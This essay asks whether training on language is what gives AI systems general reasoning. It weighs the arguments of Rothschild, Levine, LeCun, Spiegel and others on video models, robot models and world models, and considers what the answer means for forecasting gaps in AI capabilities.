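# Language training as the source of general reasoning in AI, and what it implies for forecasting capability gaps

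## The question and how language enters systems that see and act

General reasoning in AI means solving many kinds of new problems by combining steps, without training on each kind. Among AI systems, language models do most of it. They learned by predicting text, and a single model can write code, do mathematics, translate and carry out research. Researchers have tried much the same method on video. The results look impressive, but models trained to produce video have so far mainly been good at that one task.

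*Position: Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* (Yang, Walker and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that text and video are both plentiful online and both suit training by prediction, yet language models had wide effects in the world while video generation stayed largely in entertainment. A shortage of video does not explain the difference. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens (short pieces of text), according to *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026). *Beyond Language* (Midha and Song, 2024) put the training data for Dream Machine, a video model from the company Luma, at the equivalent of hundreds of trillions of tokens. That figure comes from a venture capital firm's podcast with Luma's chief scientist. It also overstates how much distinct information the video contains, since each frame mostly repeats the one before it, but even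 a much smaller figure would be a lot of data.

The results were mixed. In October 2025, *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* found that video models could keep a motion consistent over a short time but had trouble with long tasks and tasks governed by rules, and concluded that they were not yet reliable reasoners on their own. Two months later, *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* reported early successes on rule-governed puzzles, so the gap is narrowing.

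Sergey Levine, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025) that the idea of getting intelligence by predicting video is older than the idea of getting it by predicting text. He explained that text worked first because people have already reduced it to the things they care about, whereas a camera pointed out of a window records clouds, water, cars and pedestrians alike, and a model could put all its effort into predicting the clouds. In *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025), an essay for his newsletter *Learning and Control*, Levine also suggested that language models may have copied human thinking from text instead of learning about the world the way people do.

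Even if he is right about why text came first, that doesn't settle whether it has to come first. The answer affects how long forecasters should expect capability gaps to last. A capability gap is a persistent difference between how well AI does on two kinds of task, compared with people.

### How these models learn

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting them to improve the model's predictions. The model processes data as tokens, which represent words or parts of words in text and usually small patches of an image or video frame in visual data. Pretraining is the first and broadest round of training, and it uses general data rather than data for a single task.

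For text, pretraining usually means next-token prediction. Given the beginning of a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong guess receives a large penalty. Language training means training a model to predict text, including code and mathematics, in this way, usually before any other training.

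Image and video models mostly learn by diffusion. Developers mix a clean picture with random noise and train the model to remove the noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps (25 in Tong and colleagues' experiments). Flow matching, a closely related method also used in robotics, trains the model to predict the direction from the noise to the clean picture.

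Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on narrower data, such as recordings of a robot folding laundry. Researchers call it transfer when training on one kind of task or data improves results on another.

### Five ways to depend on language

A system that sees or acts can lean on language in several ways, and most current systems combine them:

- a language backbone, meaning a pretrained language model that serves as the core of the system;
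- captions, the written descriptions that developers pair with images and videos for training;
- text prompts, through which the user states the task;
- a prompt rewriter, a language model that expands or alters the user's request before a video model sees it;
- reasoning in words, where the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers or moves.

The backbone matters most in vision-language models, which take images or video together with text and answer in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an introduction to these models, calls the language model inside them the main "reasoning engine". Qwen3-VL, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a typical example. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes its three modules. A vision encoder turns an image into a grid of features, a small network called the merger compresses each two-by-two block of features into one visual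 token that the language model can process, and a Qwen3 language model does the rest. The team started with an existing language model and fitted vision to it. They first trained the merger alone, on about 67 billion tokens. They then trained all three modules together on roughly 2.1 trillion more tokens, including plain text so that the model would keep its language ability.

Language also enters Qwen3-VL in less obvious ways. An earlier Qwen model rewrote the captions of the training images to make them fuller. The model receives time in a video as text, with a timestamp such as "3.0 seconds" before each group of frames. Its vision encoder started out as SigLIP 2, which Tong and colleagues class as language-supervised because it learned from images with text.

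If Qwen3-VL lost its language-model backbone, its encoder could still produce features good enough for sorting or searching photographs, but the model could not take in a question and work towards an answer. Developers do not have to train the language model first, though. *Ovis-Embedding* (2026) describes the later Qwen3.5 as natively trained on interleaved text, image and video tokens. That is closer to joint pretraining, in which developers still use text but train one model from scratch on text and visual data together, instead of adding vision to a finished language model.

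Video generation models, which produce video from a text prompt and sometimes a first frame, use language differently. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (Ma, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents LingBot-Video, which the team designed with robots in mind. The team hopes such models can serve as world models, which predict how an environment will change, often given an action. LingBot-Video's generator is a diffusion model trained from scratch, so it has no language backbone like Qwen3-VL's. Instead, a separate small Qwen3-VL model turns the prompt into tokens, which the generator processes alongside the video. All the training data carry long structured captions that list objects, camera movements and timed actions; one describes a hand entering the frame between 2.67 and 3.67 seconds to put down a piece of food. Ordinary users don't write prompts like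 this, so a rewriter built on another Qwen model expands their request into a short description and then converts it into the caption format.

*WanPE* (Zhu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much Wan3.0, Alibaba's video generator, improves when a large language model rewrites users' requests. Sixty film professionals compared pairs of videos without knowing which system had made which. A system's score was the share of comparisons it won, plus half the share in which both videos were good. With the rewriter, Wan3.0's score rose from 46.1 to 56.7 for five-second videos and from 30.6 to 49.4 for fifteen-second ones. At thirty seconds the gain was 50.9 points. The rewriter helped more with longer videos, as one would expect if it is planning the sequence of shots. On five-second videos, Wan3.0 with raw requests did about as well as Seedance 2.0, a commercial rival using its own rewriter,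 so the generator is fairly capable on its own. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten rewriters and also finds a shift towards planning, with newer ones planning scenes where older ones add descriptive detail. Some of the gain must also come from format, since the generator learned from detailed captions and a one-line request looks unlike most of what it trained on.

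Removing captions and prompts too would be a bigger change. A video generator could still learn to continue a scene from its opening frame, and might learn a good deal about motion, but users couldn't specify in words what should happen.

The usual robot model is a vision-language-action model, which developers make by fine-tuning a vision-language model to output movements. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), an entry in a competition for simulated housework, reports that many teams still start from π0.5, which Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2025. Models in π0.5's family join PaliGemma, a vision-language model from Google, to a smaller "action expert" that learns by flow matching to produce short sequences of continuous movement. Levine explained to Patel that when the model is told to clean the kitchen, it may first write out that it needs to pick up the dish and then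 the sponge, before the action expert produces the movements.

Without its language-trained part, a robot loses what Levine considers the main benefit of recent AI for robotics, prior knowledge. For example, he says a vision-language model that sees a sign warning of a slippery floor can make a sensible guess about what happens to someone who walks there, without first having to slip. An action expert on its own would have to get all such knowledge from robot recordings, though it could perhaps still repeat movements it had practised. Losing only the written steps does less harm. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), on a Google DeepMind robot model, compared runs with and without them and found a "sizable improvement" on multi-step tasks when the model first wrote something like "move gripper to the left". The paper's explanation is that going from a broad instruction to a movement is hard, and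 a written step in between splits the job into two easier ones.

### Two tests for general reasoning

Success on a new kind of problem is a better sign of general reasoning than success on a hard one, since plenty of software solves hard problems of only one kind. Levine's example, from his conversation with Patel, is a recipe written in the International Phonetic Alphabet, the symbols dictionaries use to show the pronunciation of single words. Practically nobody writes recipes in these symbols, but a language model can, by combining two things it learned separately.

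The other test is whether a model can succeed at a task without being trained for it, which is called zero-shot learning. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the term to mean prompting a model with an instruction instead of fine-tuning it or adding task-specific parts.

A system can pass one test and not the other. A language model can translate French on request without special training, but the web is full of French text with English next to it, so the problem is hardly new to the model. Novelty is also harder to establish, because people outside the developer seldom know what the training data contain. Levine's claim that a model has never seen a phonetic recipe is therefore a guess, though a very good one.

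When a system has several parts, it can also be hard to tell which part solved a task. Wiedemer and colleagues tested Google's Veo 3 together with its prompt rewriter, and they think it likely that the Sudoku solutions came from the rewriter. Removing the rewriter would not rule out a role for language, because the training data of current video models already contains language, as *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* points out.

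### Necessary, sufficient or just cheapest

Arguments about language and AI often run together three claims that need different evidence.

The necessity claim is that no system will reason generally without language training. A single clear counterexample would refute it, but no number of successful language-based systems can prove it, because they show only that language training is one way to achieve general reasoning.

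The sufficiency claim is that reasoning learned from text, once joined to sensors and tools, is enough for visual and physical tasks too. Either this claim or the necessity claim could be true without the other. For example, language training might be indispensable and still leave a robot unable to fold a shirt. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* provides slight evidence for sufficiency. The team handed 14 tasks to an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, after finding that the agent could solve some tasks that their fine-tuned robot model could not. But this was in simulation, and the team kept the robot model for the other tasks.

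A much weaker claim is that language has only been the easiest route to general reasoning so far. Huge amounts of text were available, the people who wrote it had already done the work of abstraction, and methods for learning from it matured early. Someone can accept this claim and reject both of the stronger ones. The data-gap claim goes further and predicts that other data would also produce general reasoning, with enough of it and suitable training.

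Even if every good system uses language, the necessity claim does not follow, as LingBot-Video shows. Ma and colleagues explain that its rewriter is meant to close the gap between the long captions used in training and the short prompts that people type. Removing the rewriter would very likely make the videos worse, but this dependence comes from the team's choice of caption format. A generator trained on short prompts would need a rewriter much less. The rewriter has no bearing on how much general reasoning video alone can teach.

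The same caution applies to backbones. Physical Intelligence builds on Gemma, a language model that Google offers as a free download. A robotics company will use a free model that was expensive to train, whether or not another method could reach the same result. Tong and colleagues point out that most projects combining text and vision start from a pretrained language model, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned from the new training and what it already had. To avoid this problem, they trained models from scratch on text and visual data together.

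## The case that reasoning comes from language

Convenience explains much of why so many AI systems use language, but not why nobody has built a system that reasons as generally without it. Some researchers think the explanation lies in language itself, and the philosopher Daniel Rothschild has made the fullest case for this view. In *Language and Thought* (2024), he treats the development of AI as an enormous experiment on what language does for thinking. He interprets the result as showing that only systems with extensive language training reason well across domains. A domain is a subject matter such as number, location, physical causes or other people's goals, and general reasoning in his sense means drawing on several of them in a single inference.

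For instance, Rothschild asked ChatGPT what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. ChatGPT answered that the roll would move toward the low side and might fall off the edge, which is right if the roll is lying on its side. Rothschild also argues that language models must have learned something besides English, in reply to the objection that they work in only one domain, language. He imagines a system that is fluent in English but, when asked why US states have different birds as mascots, replies that birds build nests in many states. That system would have mastered English and still be unable to reason.

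The other half of Rothschild's claim, that nothing else reasons this well, is harder to establish. He points to game-playing systems, which need hundreds of hours of practice on each game, while people pick up a new game quickly. He says he would be proved wrong by, for example, a video model with no language training that continued scenes in ways that took strong reasoning about causes, people and numbers. He wrote this in the summer of 2024, and in a note from May 2026 he said that newer reasoning models and world models would not significantly change the argument.

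Hardly anyone has tested whether an AI system can learn general reasoning without language. Today's video models continue scenes far better than those of 2024, but they learned from captions, so they can't serve as counterexamples however good they get. No developer has spent as much on a language-free system as developers spend on a leading language model. The lack of a counterexample is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the case depends on the arguments for why language should matter so much.

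### Text as a record of thinking

Levine's essay, *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, proposes that language models copied human thinking from text. He calls this an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains" and thinks the copy is crude. His proposal is an alternative to the view that minds learn the same way language models do. The argument for that view is that scientists tend to trust a theory that is simple and predicts well, such as Hooke's law for springs, and predicting the next word is a simple method that produces abilities like those of a mind.

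The argument has two premises. First, what people write next depends partly on what they are thinking, so a model can predict text better by modelling their thinking. Second, a camera records the world, not people's thoughts about it, so a model can get very good at predicting video while learning little about thought. Suppose someone writes, "The shop shuts at five and the bus takes forty minutes, so I have to leave by". Doing the subtraction helps predict the next words. A film of the same person would show them putting on a coat at twenty past four, and a model could learn to predict how the coat moves without learning about the shop, the bus or the subtraction.

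If language models are copies, they should resemble people in measurable ways, and some evidence suggests they do. *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (Carroll, 2026) is an interview with a philosopher who draws on the methods of cognitive science to argue that these models think more like people than we suppose. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described research that compared language models with the brains of people looking at pictures. When two pictures produced similar brain activity, their captions produced similar representations in the model.

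But the resemblance could arise because both have learned about the same world. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) covers researchers who argue that vision models and language models represent things more similarly as they become more powerful. If a model trained on pictures forms much the same idea of a dog as a language model does, it can't have copied that idea from a writer. Having an idea of a dog falls far short of reasoning, though, and Levine's argument is strongest for things like the bus and the shop.

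Levine's explanation counts against the necessity claim, although he is easily mistaken for a defender of it. He argues that people first acquired their picture of the world through experience, using a learning algorithm that nobody has identified, and that language models were built without anyone having to find it. A defender of necessity could answer that human learners have language to help them. But Levine clearly thinks a machine could learn from experience if someone worked out how.

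Levine told Patel that he thinks part of the answer is having a goal. Someone who knows they will be playing tennis knows what to look for when they watch sport, but someone who finds out only after a year of watching has mostly wasted the year. A robot with a job to do has the same advantage over a model that only watches. Levine therefore expects models that learn by controlling robots to get more out of other data, including video, though he doesn't consider this a "silver bullet".

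Some critics agree that language models copy people but see that as the problem. *General Reasoning Requires Learning to Reason from the Get-go* (2025) tested language models on algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages and found that their reasoning carried over poorly. It attributes this to the models learning reasoning and knowledge without separating the two. It proposes teaching a model to reason before training it on natural language, using artificial tasks and reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for success). The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* likewise suggests that AI's uneven abilities come from training it to mimic human language.

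Developers have mostly used reinforcement learning after language training, and it has worked very well. The AI researcher Shunyu Yao writes in *The Second Half* that reinforcement learning finally generalizes, thanks to a recipe that uses language and reasoning. If he is right, a model first learns by copying human text, then gains much of its remaining ability through practice. That would explain how a model can do things that none of the people it learned from could do, which is hard to explain by copying alone. It leaves open how much initial training a model needs, and whether that training has to use text.

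The second premise is also only roughly true. A lot of video shows people lecturing, arguing or mending engines, and their thinking affects what happens next. But viewers get much of the thinking in a lecture from the spoken language.

### How much reasoning a recording holds

Even Bill Peebles, who led OpenAI's Sora video model team, said on Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *OpenAI Sora 2 Team* that video has much lower "intelligence per bit" than text. Rothschild compares the message "your bicycle has been stolen", which takes about 200 bits to store, with fifteen seconds of low-quality video of the theft, which takes about 12 million. The video also shows the thief's face and how the lock broke, but nearly all of that data is unnecessary if you only want to know that the bicycle is gone.

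A short proof shows why this matters for training. The following proof has 83 characters, so it takes up 83 bytes: "Two odd numbers can be written 2a+1 and 2b+1. Their sum is 2(a+b+1), which is even." A one-minute film of someone writing it on a whiteboard would take up 6 million bytes at Rothschild's rate of 100 kilobytes per second, about 72,000 times as much.

A model that can do the algebra will predict the last digit in the formula, the 1 inside the brackets, with near certainty. Without the algebra, it might give all ten digits equal probability, for a loss of about 3.3 bits (the base-2 logarithm of ten). If a good language model's loss is about one bit per character, its loss on the whole proof is around 80 bits, so this one piece of algebra accounts for about 4% of the total. Training will therefore push the model quite hard to learn it.

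In the film, knowing the algebra still saves only 3.3 bits out of 48 million, or about one part in 15 million, so a model would gain more from better predictions of the writer's sleeve. This comparison is unfair to video, because a good model would need very few bits to encode a whiteboard that hardly changes between frames. Rothschild notes that the difficulty of prediction depends on how the probabilities are spread, not on the number of possibilities. But even if the film shrank a thousandfold, the algebra would be only one part in 15,000. Video models use a different penalty from language models, but the imbalance is much the same. Rothschild, like Levine, adds that much of the abstraction is already done in text.

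Density can make learning slow and expensive, but it can't make it impossible. The film contains the entire proof. It even contains things that the finished text leaves out, such as where the writer paused or crossed something out. Peebles's own reply is about quantity: he thinks the total intelligence in all existing video is much higher than in text, and he finds it hard to imagine ever running out. He went further and said he wouldn't be surprised if video alone were enough to build a general-purpose simulator of the world. (That falls short of saying it could produce a system that answers questions or proves theorems.)

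Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, explains in LeCun and Manyika (2026) that he concentrated on video because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". Learning from video by prediction turned out to be much harder than learning from text. LeCun is among the best-known critics of relying on language models, so his agreement on this point is stronger evidence than a language enthusiast's would be. The density argument makes a good case that text is the most efficient way to teach reasoning, at least with training methods that make a model predict all of its input, but it gives little support to the idea that text is the only way.

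### Discrete symbols and written steps

Text is also made of separate symbols, with a limited number of options for the next one. Rothschild compares text with chess and Go, where neural networks succeeded early. These games offer a finite number of moves at each turn, and a few characters can describe any position exactly.

Discrete text helps because a model can list every possible next word and assign each a probability. If a sentence could continue with "left" or "right", the model can give each word a probability of one half. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. If a ball might roll either way, a simple model that has to give one best guess for each pixel will tend to predict a faint smear in both places. According to Rothschild, LeCun stated in his 2024 lecture slides that generative prediction worked only for text and other discrete data. Diffusion models have since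 greatly weakened that objection, because they can produce a sharp video of one outcome on one run and of the other outcome on another.

Rothschild points out that separate symbols aren't enough. Chess notation is exact and compact, but you can't use it to discuss the weather. Language is unusual because it is compact and can also describe almost anything.

Much of language's power comes from how freely words combine. Anyone who understands "Mary loves John" can understand "John loves Mary", and Lupyan et al. (2026), in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?*, note that language models learn this ability from training on text. They put even more weight on vocabulary. Very few people could invent a system of number words, but nearly everyone can learn one, and the same is true of thousands of other abstractions that earlier generations worked out. A model trained on text learns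 these abstractions from it, while a model trained only on video would have to rediscover the useful ones or find others that serve the same purpose.

Written symbols also make long reasoning easier. Charles Darwin thought that a long train of thought needed words, just as a long calculation needs figures or algebra. If each step of an argument has a 99% chance of being right, a hundred steps will all be right only about 37% of the time, so it helps a lot to be able to go back, find the bad step and fix it. A written 7 is still a 7 when the model returns to it, and another program or a person can check it.

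However, a model may not need to write its steps down. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) presents VLoop, a method that gives a video-language model more hidden computation instead of a longer chain of written or hidden steps. VLoop improved on its base model on every benchmark. Its average gain was more than four times the largest gain from the rival methods, which included reasoning in words, and it ran much faster. This is good evidence that words are poorly suited to some reasoning about video, but much weaker evidence about the role of language in training, because VLoop's base model includes a language model that had already learned from text.

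Words also leave out detail that physical work requires. "Pick up the egg" doesn't specify how hard to squeeze. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* says robot models built on vision-language models hit a "grounding wall" because they still have to learn from robot data how words and pixels map to movements. The post suggests starting from a video model instead. NVIDIA sells the chips that train both kinds, so it has no obvious reason to prefer one. This is an objection to the claim that language is sufficient. The video models also take instructions in language, so they don't show that a robot could do without it.

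### What language does for human thought

Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about language and thought long before language models existed, and Rothschild sets out the main camps. Daniel Dennett took one of the most extreme positions, suggesting in 1996 that a mind with language may be so different from one without it that we shouldn't call them both minds. He had earlier written that we have concepts because we have language. Elizabeth Spelke and Peter Carruthers made a narrower claim, that language lets people combine ideas from separate mental systems. The phrase "left of the blue wall", for example, joins a direction to a colour.

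Jerry Fodor held instead that people think in an inner language that precedes any they speak, and use English or Japanese to express the result. Steven Pinker argued that language is brief because speech is slow, and that thoughts within one head needn't be. Rothschild replies that moving a detailed thought around the brain may be easy, but drawing conclusions from it is harder when most of the detail is irrelevant. He also thinks language models undermine Fodor's view that a system couldn't learn to reason in a natural language without first having an inner one.

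The sceptics' best evidence comes from brain research. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, by Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, separates skill with the forms of language from skill in using it to get things done. They report that the brain has a network for processing language that doesn't handle logical or social reasoning. Lupyan et al. answer that brain functions can become separate with practice, so a division in adults doesn't show that reasoning developed independently of language. Part of their evidence comes from aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage. Their answer seems right, but it shows only that the brain scans leave the question open.

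Rothschild accepts that language may not be necessary for any kind of thought that researchers have tested, but he holds that it makes some kinds of inference much easier. He also points out that a language model learns both a language and a vast amount of information about the world from the same text, so its success doesn't show whether the language or the information mattered more.

### Who holds the necessity claim

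The arguments for language imply different substitutes for it. If Levine is right that models copy thinking, the best substitute would be another record of people thinking, such as recordings of everything they do on a computer. If language's advantage is its density, more video would help, as would a way to remove the irrelevant parts. If the advantage comes from discrete symbols that combine freely, artificial puzzles might work even though no person wrote them. None of these arguments rules out every substitute, and most people who make them don't claim that language is irreplaceable.

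Levine and Peebles both expect a great deal from learning without text. Rothschild says general reasoning is beyond language-free AI "for now" and calls this an empirical claim that new systems could falsify. In *Language agents*, the computer scientist Yu Su says that people and animals can think without language but that language immensely increases this ability. Dennett's view that concepts depend on language would come close to implying the necessity claim, but he formed that view by thinking about people and animals.

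Among current researchers, Lupyan et al. come closest to claiming that language is necessary for general reasoning. They expect AI trained without language to match the intelligence of animals but to "struggle" with more distinctively human abilities, such as a sophisticated understanding of other minds, reasoning by analogy and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival. They say the most direct test would compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, using nonverbal versions of the same tasks. Their prediction is weaker than the necessity claim, because a model could struggle with these abilities and still acquire them. If a model eventually learned to reason by analogy from silent film, after far more training than a language model needs, that would fit their prediction but be strong evidence against the necessity claim.

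## The case that other data could teach reasoning too

People who reject the necessity claim disagree about what could replace text. A group at Google DeepMind thinks the method that produced language models will also work on video. Yann LeCun thinks the method is the problem, and that a machine should learn to predict the consequences of its actions without rendering them as images. If the DeepMind group is right, video generators should reason better as developers scale them up, whereas LeCun would expect scaling mostly to improve the quality of the videos.

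### The same recipe with video

Wiedemer and colleagues compare computer vision today to language processing a few years ago. Computer vision still relies on specialised models, for example to outline the objects in a photograph, and researchers used to build separate models to translate, answer questions and summarise. Then developers trained large models to continue text from the web, and users could get all of these language tasks done by asking. This took a large model, training to generate a continuation, and a web's worth of data, and video generators now have all three.

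They also suggest that a video model could reason by using frames the way a language model uses written steps. To solve a maze, it has to tell the walls from the floor and then move a marker a little further along the path in each frame, so every frame records the progress so far. They call this "chain-of-frames", after "chain-of-thought", the usual name for reasoning in words. They found the trend encouraging. Given ten attempts, Veo 2 solved 14% of small mazes, and Veo 3, released a few months later, solved 78%.

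They predict general-purpose understanding of *vision*, which is a weaker claim than the data-gap claim. A model could outline any object and solve any maze and still be unable to work out a tax bill. It takes a separate argument to show that video would also teach abstractions that are not visible in it.

This recipe has had one great success, with text. If it worked because text is special, for the reasons Rothschild and Levine give, using it on other data won't achieve much. Defenders can fairly reply that early language models also reasoned badly, and that few people would have guessed from them what larger ones could do. But this reply makes the data-gap claim hard to refute, because defenders can blame any failure on too little data. The claim would be more useful to forecasters if defenders said roughly how much video would be enough, or how fast scores should rise.

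### Sound instead of captions

Alexi Gladstone (2026), in *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, wants to drop text from the training of multimodal systems, which handle several kinds of data. He predicts that in perhaps five to ten years the strongest of these systems will learn from video and audio, and text will remain only as a convenience for users.

Sight helps people learn to reason, so seeing pictures ought to help a model reason in words. But he says that nobody has observed this transfer, and that adding vision to a language model often makes its reasoning in text worse. His first claim is too strong, since *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 OpenAI report in which training on images improved results on text.

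Gladstone thinks the cause is a poor match between the two kinds of data. He describes a photograph of a boat between two mountainsides in more than 90 words and still leaves out the shade of each tree and the pattern of the ripples. Video and sound match without anyone labeling them. When a door slams, for example, the bang and the picture arrive together. They are also easy to collect, since you can just go outside and press record. He would bet that this match is a big part of why Veo 3, which generates sound along with video, works so well, but he offers no experiment to support this.

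Gladstone is bothered that language leaves out detail, but Rothschild likes language for that reason. A caption might mention a boat and leave out the ripples in the water. That omission is a problem for a model learning to see, but it may help a model learning to reason because it singles out the boat. Recorded sound raises another difficulty because a lot of it is speech, so a model that learned to reason from it might have done so from the spoken language. Such a model would refute the claim that a model has to learn from text, but not the deeper idea that it has to learn from language.

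### LeCun's case against relying on text

LeCun spent twelve years as chief AI scientist at Meta and left in late 2025 to start AMI Labs, which builds world models. *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that AMI Labs has $1.03 billion in funding. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence.

LeCun gave his reasons in a September 2026 keynote to computer vision researchers, which the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) published in translation as *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026). He granted that AI writes code, does mathematics and wins mathematical olympiads. But he argued that a seventeen-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while companies with billions of hours of driving data still can't build a car that drives itself everywhere. He also said that no robot can clear the table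 and load a dishwasher, which a ten-year-old can do almost without instruction.

LeCun judges intelligence by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of tasks it can learn. He dislikes the phrase "general intelligence" because people are specialised too. But his test is whether a system can cope with a situation it never trained for, which is very close to what most people mean by general reasoning.

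LeCun also compares quantities of data. A typical language model trains on about 30 trillion tokens of two or three bytes each, or roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, which would take one person some 400,000 years to read. A child's optic nerves have about two million fibres, and LeCun assumes that each carries about one byte a second. Leiphone's version gives a four-year-old 60,000 waking hours, which can't be right, because four years contain only 35,000 hours. At eleven waking hours a day, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, and has received about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the optic nerves, roughly as much as the language model.

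By LeCun's comparison, a small child has taken in as much data as the largest text collections hold. But bytes are a poor measure of what a learner can use. A film of someone writing out a proof takes up far more bytes than the written proof, yet contains no more of the argument. The comparison is good evidence that text leaves out most of what people see, but not that it leaves out anything they need in order to reason.

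### Predicting without drawing

LeCun is just as critical of video generators. If you point a camera at the corner of a room, the next frame may depend on whether someone walks in, which you can't predict from the current frame. He concludes that predicting pixels is the wrong problem. A diffusion model can generate one possible visitor, but it also has to generate the visitor's face and shirt, which a robot doesn't need in order to avoid a collision.

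His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns each observation into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a predictor tries to work out one representation from another. In video, for example, it might predict the representation of a hidden part of a clip from the visible part. The penalty depends on the distance between the predicted numbers and the actual ones:

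loss = distance(predictor(*f*(*x*)), *f*(*y*)) + Ω(*f*)

Here *f* is the encoder, *x* is the model's input and *y* is what it has to predict. Without the last term, the encoder could make prediction perfect but useless by giving every scene the same numbers, so Ω penalises representations that are all alike. Trained this way, the encoder should keep what it can predict, such as the path of a thrown ball, and drop what it can't, such as the fluttering of leaves behind it. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

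### How such a model plans an action

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a version that controls a robot arm. It first learned from internet video and then from a small amount of robot video, which taught it how actions change a scene. Suppose the arm has to push a cup across a table. The system works as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image into one representation and a picture of the goal, with the cup in its new place, into another.
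2. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, each a few steps long.
3. For each sequence, the predictor works out the representation that would result.
4. The planner scores each sequence by adding up the differences between the predicted numbers and the goal's numbers.
5. It keeps the best sequences, draws a new batch close to them, and repeats this several times.
6. The robot carries out only the first action of the winning sequence. Then it takes a new image and plans again.

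To see how the scoring works, imagine a representation with only two numbers, the cup's position and its height. The cup is at (2, 0) and the goal is (5, 0). Pushing the cup right three times leads to (5, 0), a distance of 0 from the goal. Lifting it three times leads to (2, 3), a distance of |2 − 5| + |3 − 0| = 6, so the planner would push. Real representations contain many more numbers, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for, but the arithmetic is the same. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) includes a small working example in which an agent plans a route through two rooms.

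The method uses no words and can search for longer when a problem is hard. LeCun contrasts this with a language model, which does a fixed amount of computation for each token and has to write extra tokens to do more. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, since writing more tokens for harder problems is also a way of searching for longer.

A bigger limitation is that the goal has to be a picture. A photograph can show that a cup is in the right place, but not that a contract is honest or a program is free of bugs. Planning a holiday is also much harder than planning a few arm movements. LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes to handle longer plans with a hierarchy of representations, in which the more abstract ones cover longer stretches of time. If that worked, the top level of a plan might be "get to the airport" and the level below it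 "find a taxi". A machine that learned only from video would have to discover such abstractions for itself.

### Starting from a body

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, also thinks AI should begin with the physical world, though he mainly criticizes the practice of joining separate models. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025), an essay for the online magazine The Gradient, he argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) has to be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food. He doesn't think anyone can turn all such problems into problems about symbols.

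His opponents often cite an experiment with the board game Othello. Researchers trained a model on lists of legal moves and found that they could read the state of the board from the model's internal activity, although it had never been shown a board. Spiegel replies that Othello is a special case because the list of moves completely determines the position, and two people can play the game with pen and paper. He argues that a physical task like sweeping a floor can't be done on paper, and that no description fully captures the state of a real kitchen.

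Spiegel conjectures that language models have learned a huge number of rules about words and very little about the world. A person knows that "the fridge is in the apple" is wrong because fridges are bigger than apples. A model could get the same result from a rule that apples go in fridges and never the reverse, and with enough text it could learn such a rule for nearly everything. This would explain why a model might sound sensible about fridges, but it has more trouble explaining success on new problems, where no ready-made rule applies.

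He thinks adding cameras and motors to a language model won't fix this. Developers usually train a separate part for each kind of data and then map everything into one shared space, yet one picture can have many captions, and a robot can carry out one instruction with many movements. He also complains that models trained on human text learn the concepts people have already formed rather than how to form new ones. He would prefer a single perception system for text, images and video, and a single action system for writing, handling objects and moving around, so that any specialisation develops through interaction with the world.

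Spiegel's approach would be hard to scale. He himself says that language models succeeded because a large supply of text already existed to train on, and that nothing similar exists for embodied experience. His approach therefore has a worse data gap than video does.

### What progress in mathematics does to the argument

Systems built mainly on text have kept improving, which is a problem for both LeCun's and Spiegel's arguments. By late 2026 they had solved mathematical problems that people had worked on for decades, and could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

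LeCun's test for intelligence is whether a system can cope with something new. By that test, AI systems are intelligent, at least in mathematics, because they have found proofs that nobody had found before and that they can't have memorised. LeCun also says that people mistake accumulated knowledge and separate skills for intelligence, and that a system trained for a task in advance is only following a recipe. That is a reasonable objection when the evidence is a bar exam, but it doesn't apply to a new proof.

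He and Spiegel reply more convincingly that mathematics and software are made of symbols. LeCun points to Moravec's paradox, that computers are good at integrals and chess but bad at things any animal can do. If that still holds, we can infer little from success in mathematics about when a robot will load a dishwasher. The need for so much text also supports his complaint about slow learning. But this reply mainly counts against the sufficiency claim. It gives much less support to the idea that language is a detour on the way to reasoning, since language training reached reasoning in mathematics and software before other approaches did.

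### Whether different data lead to the same place

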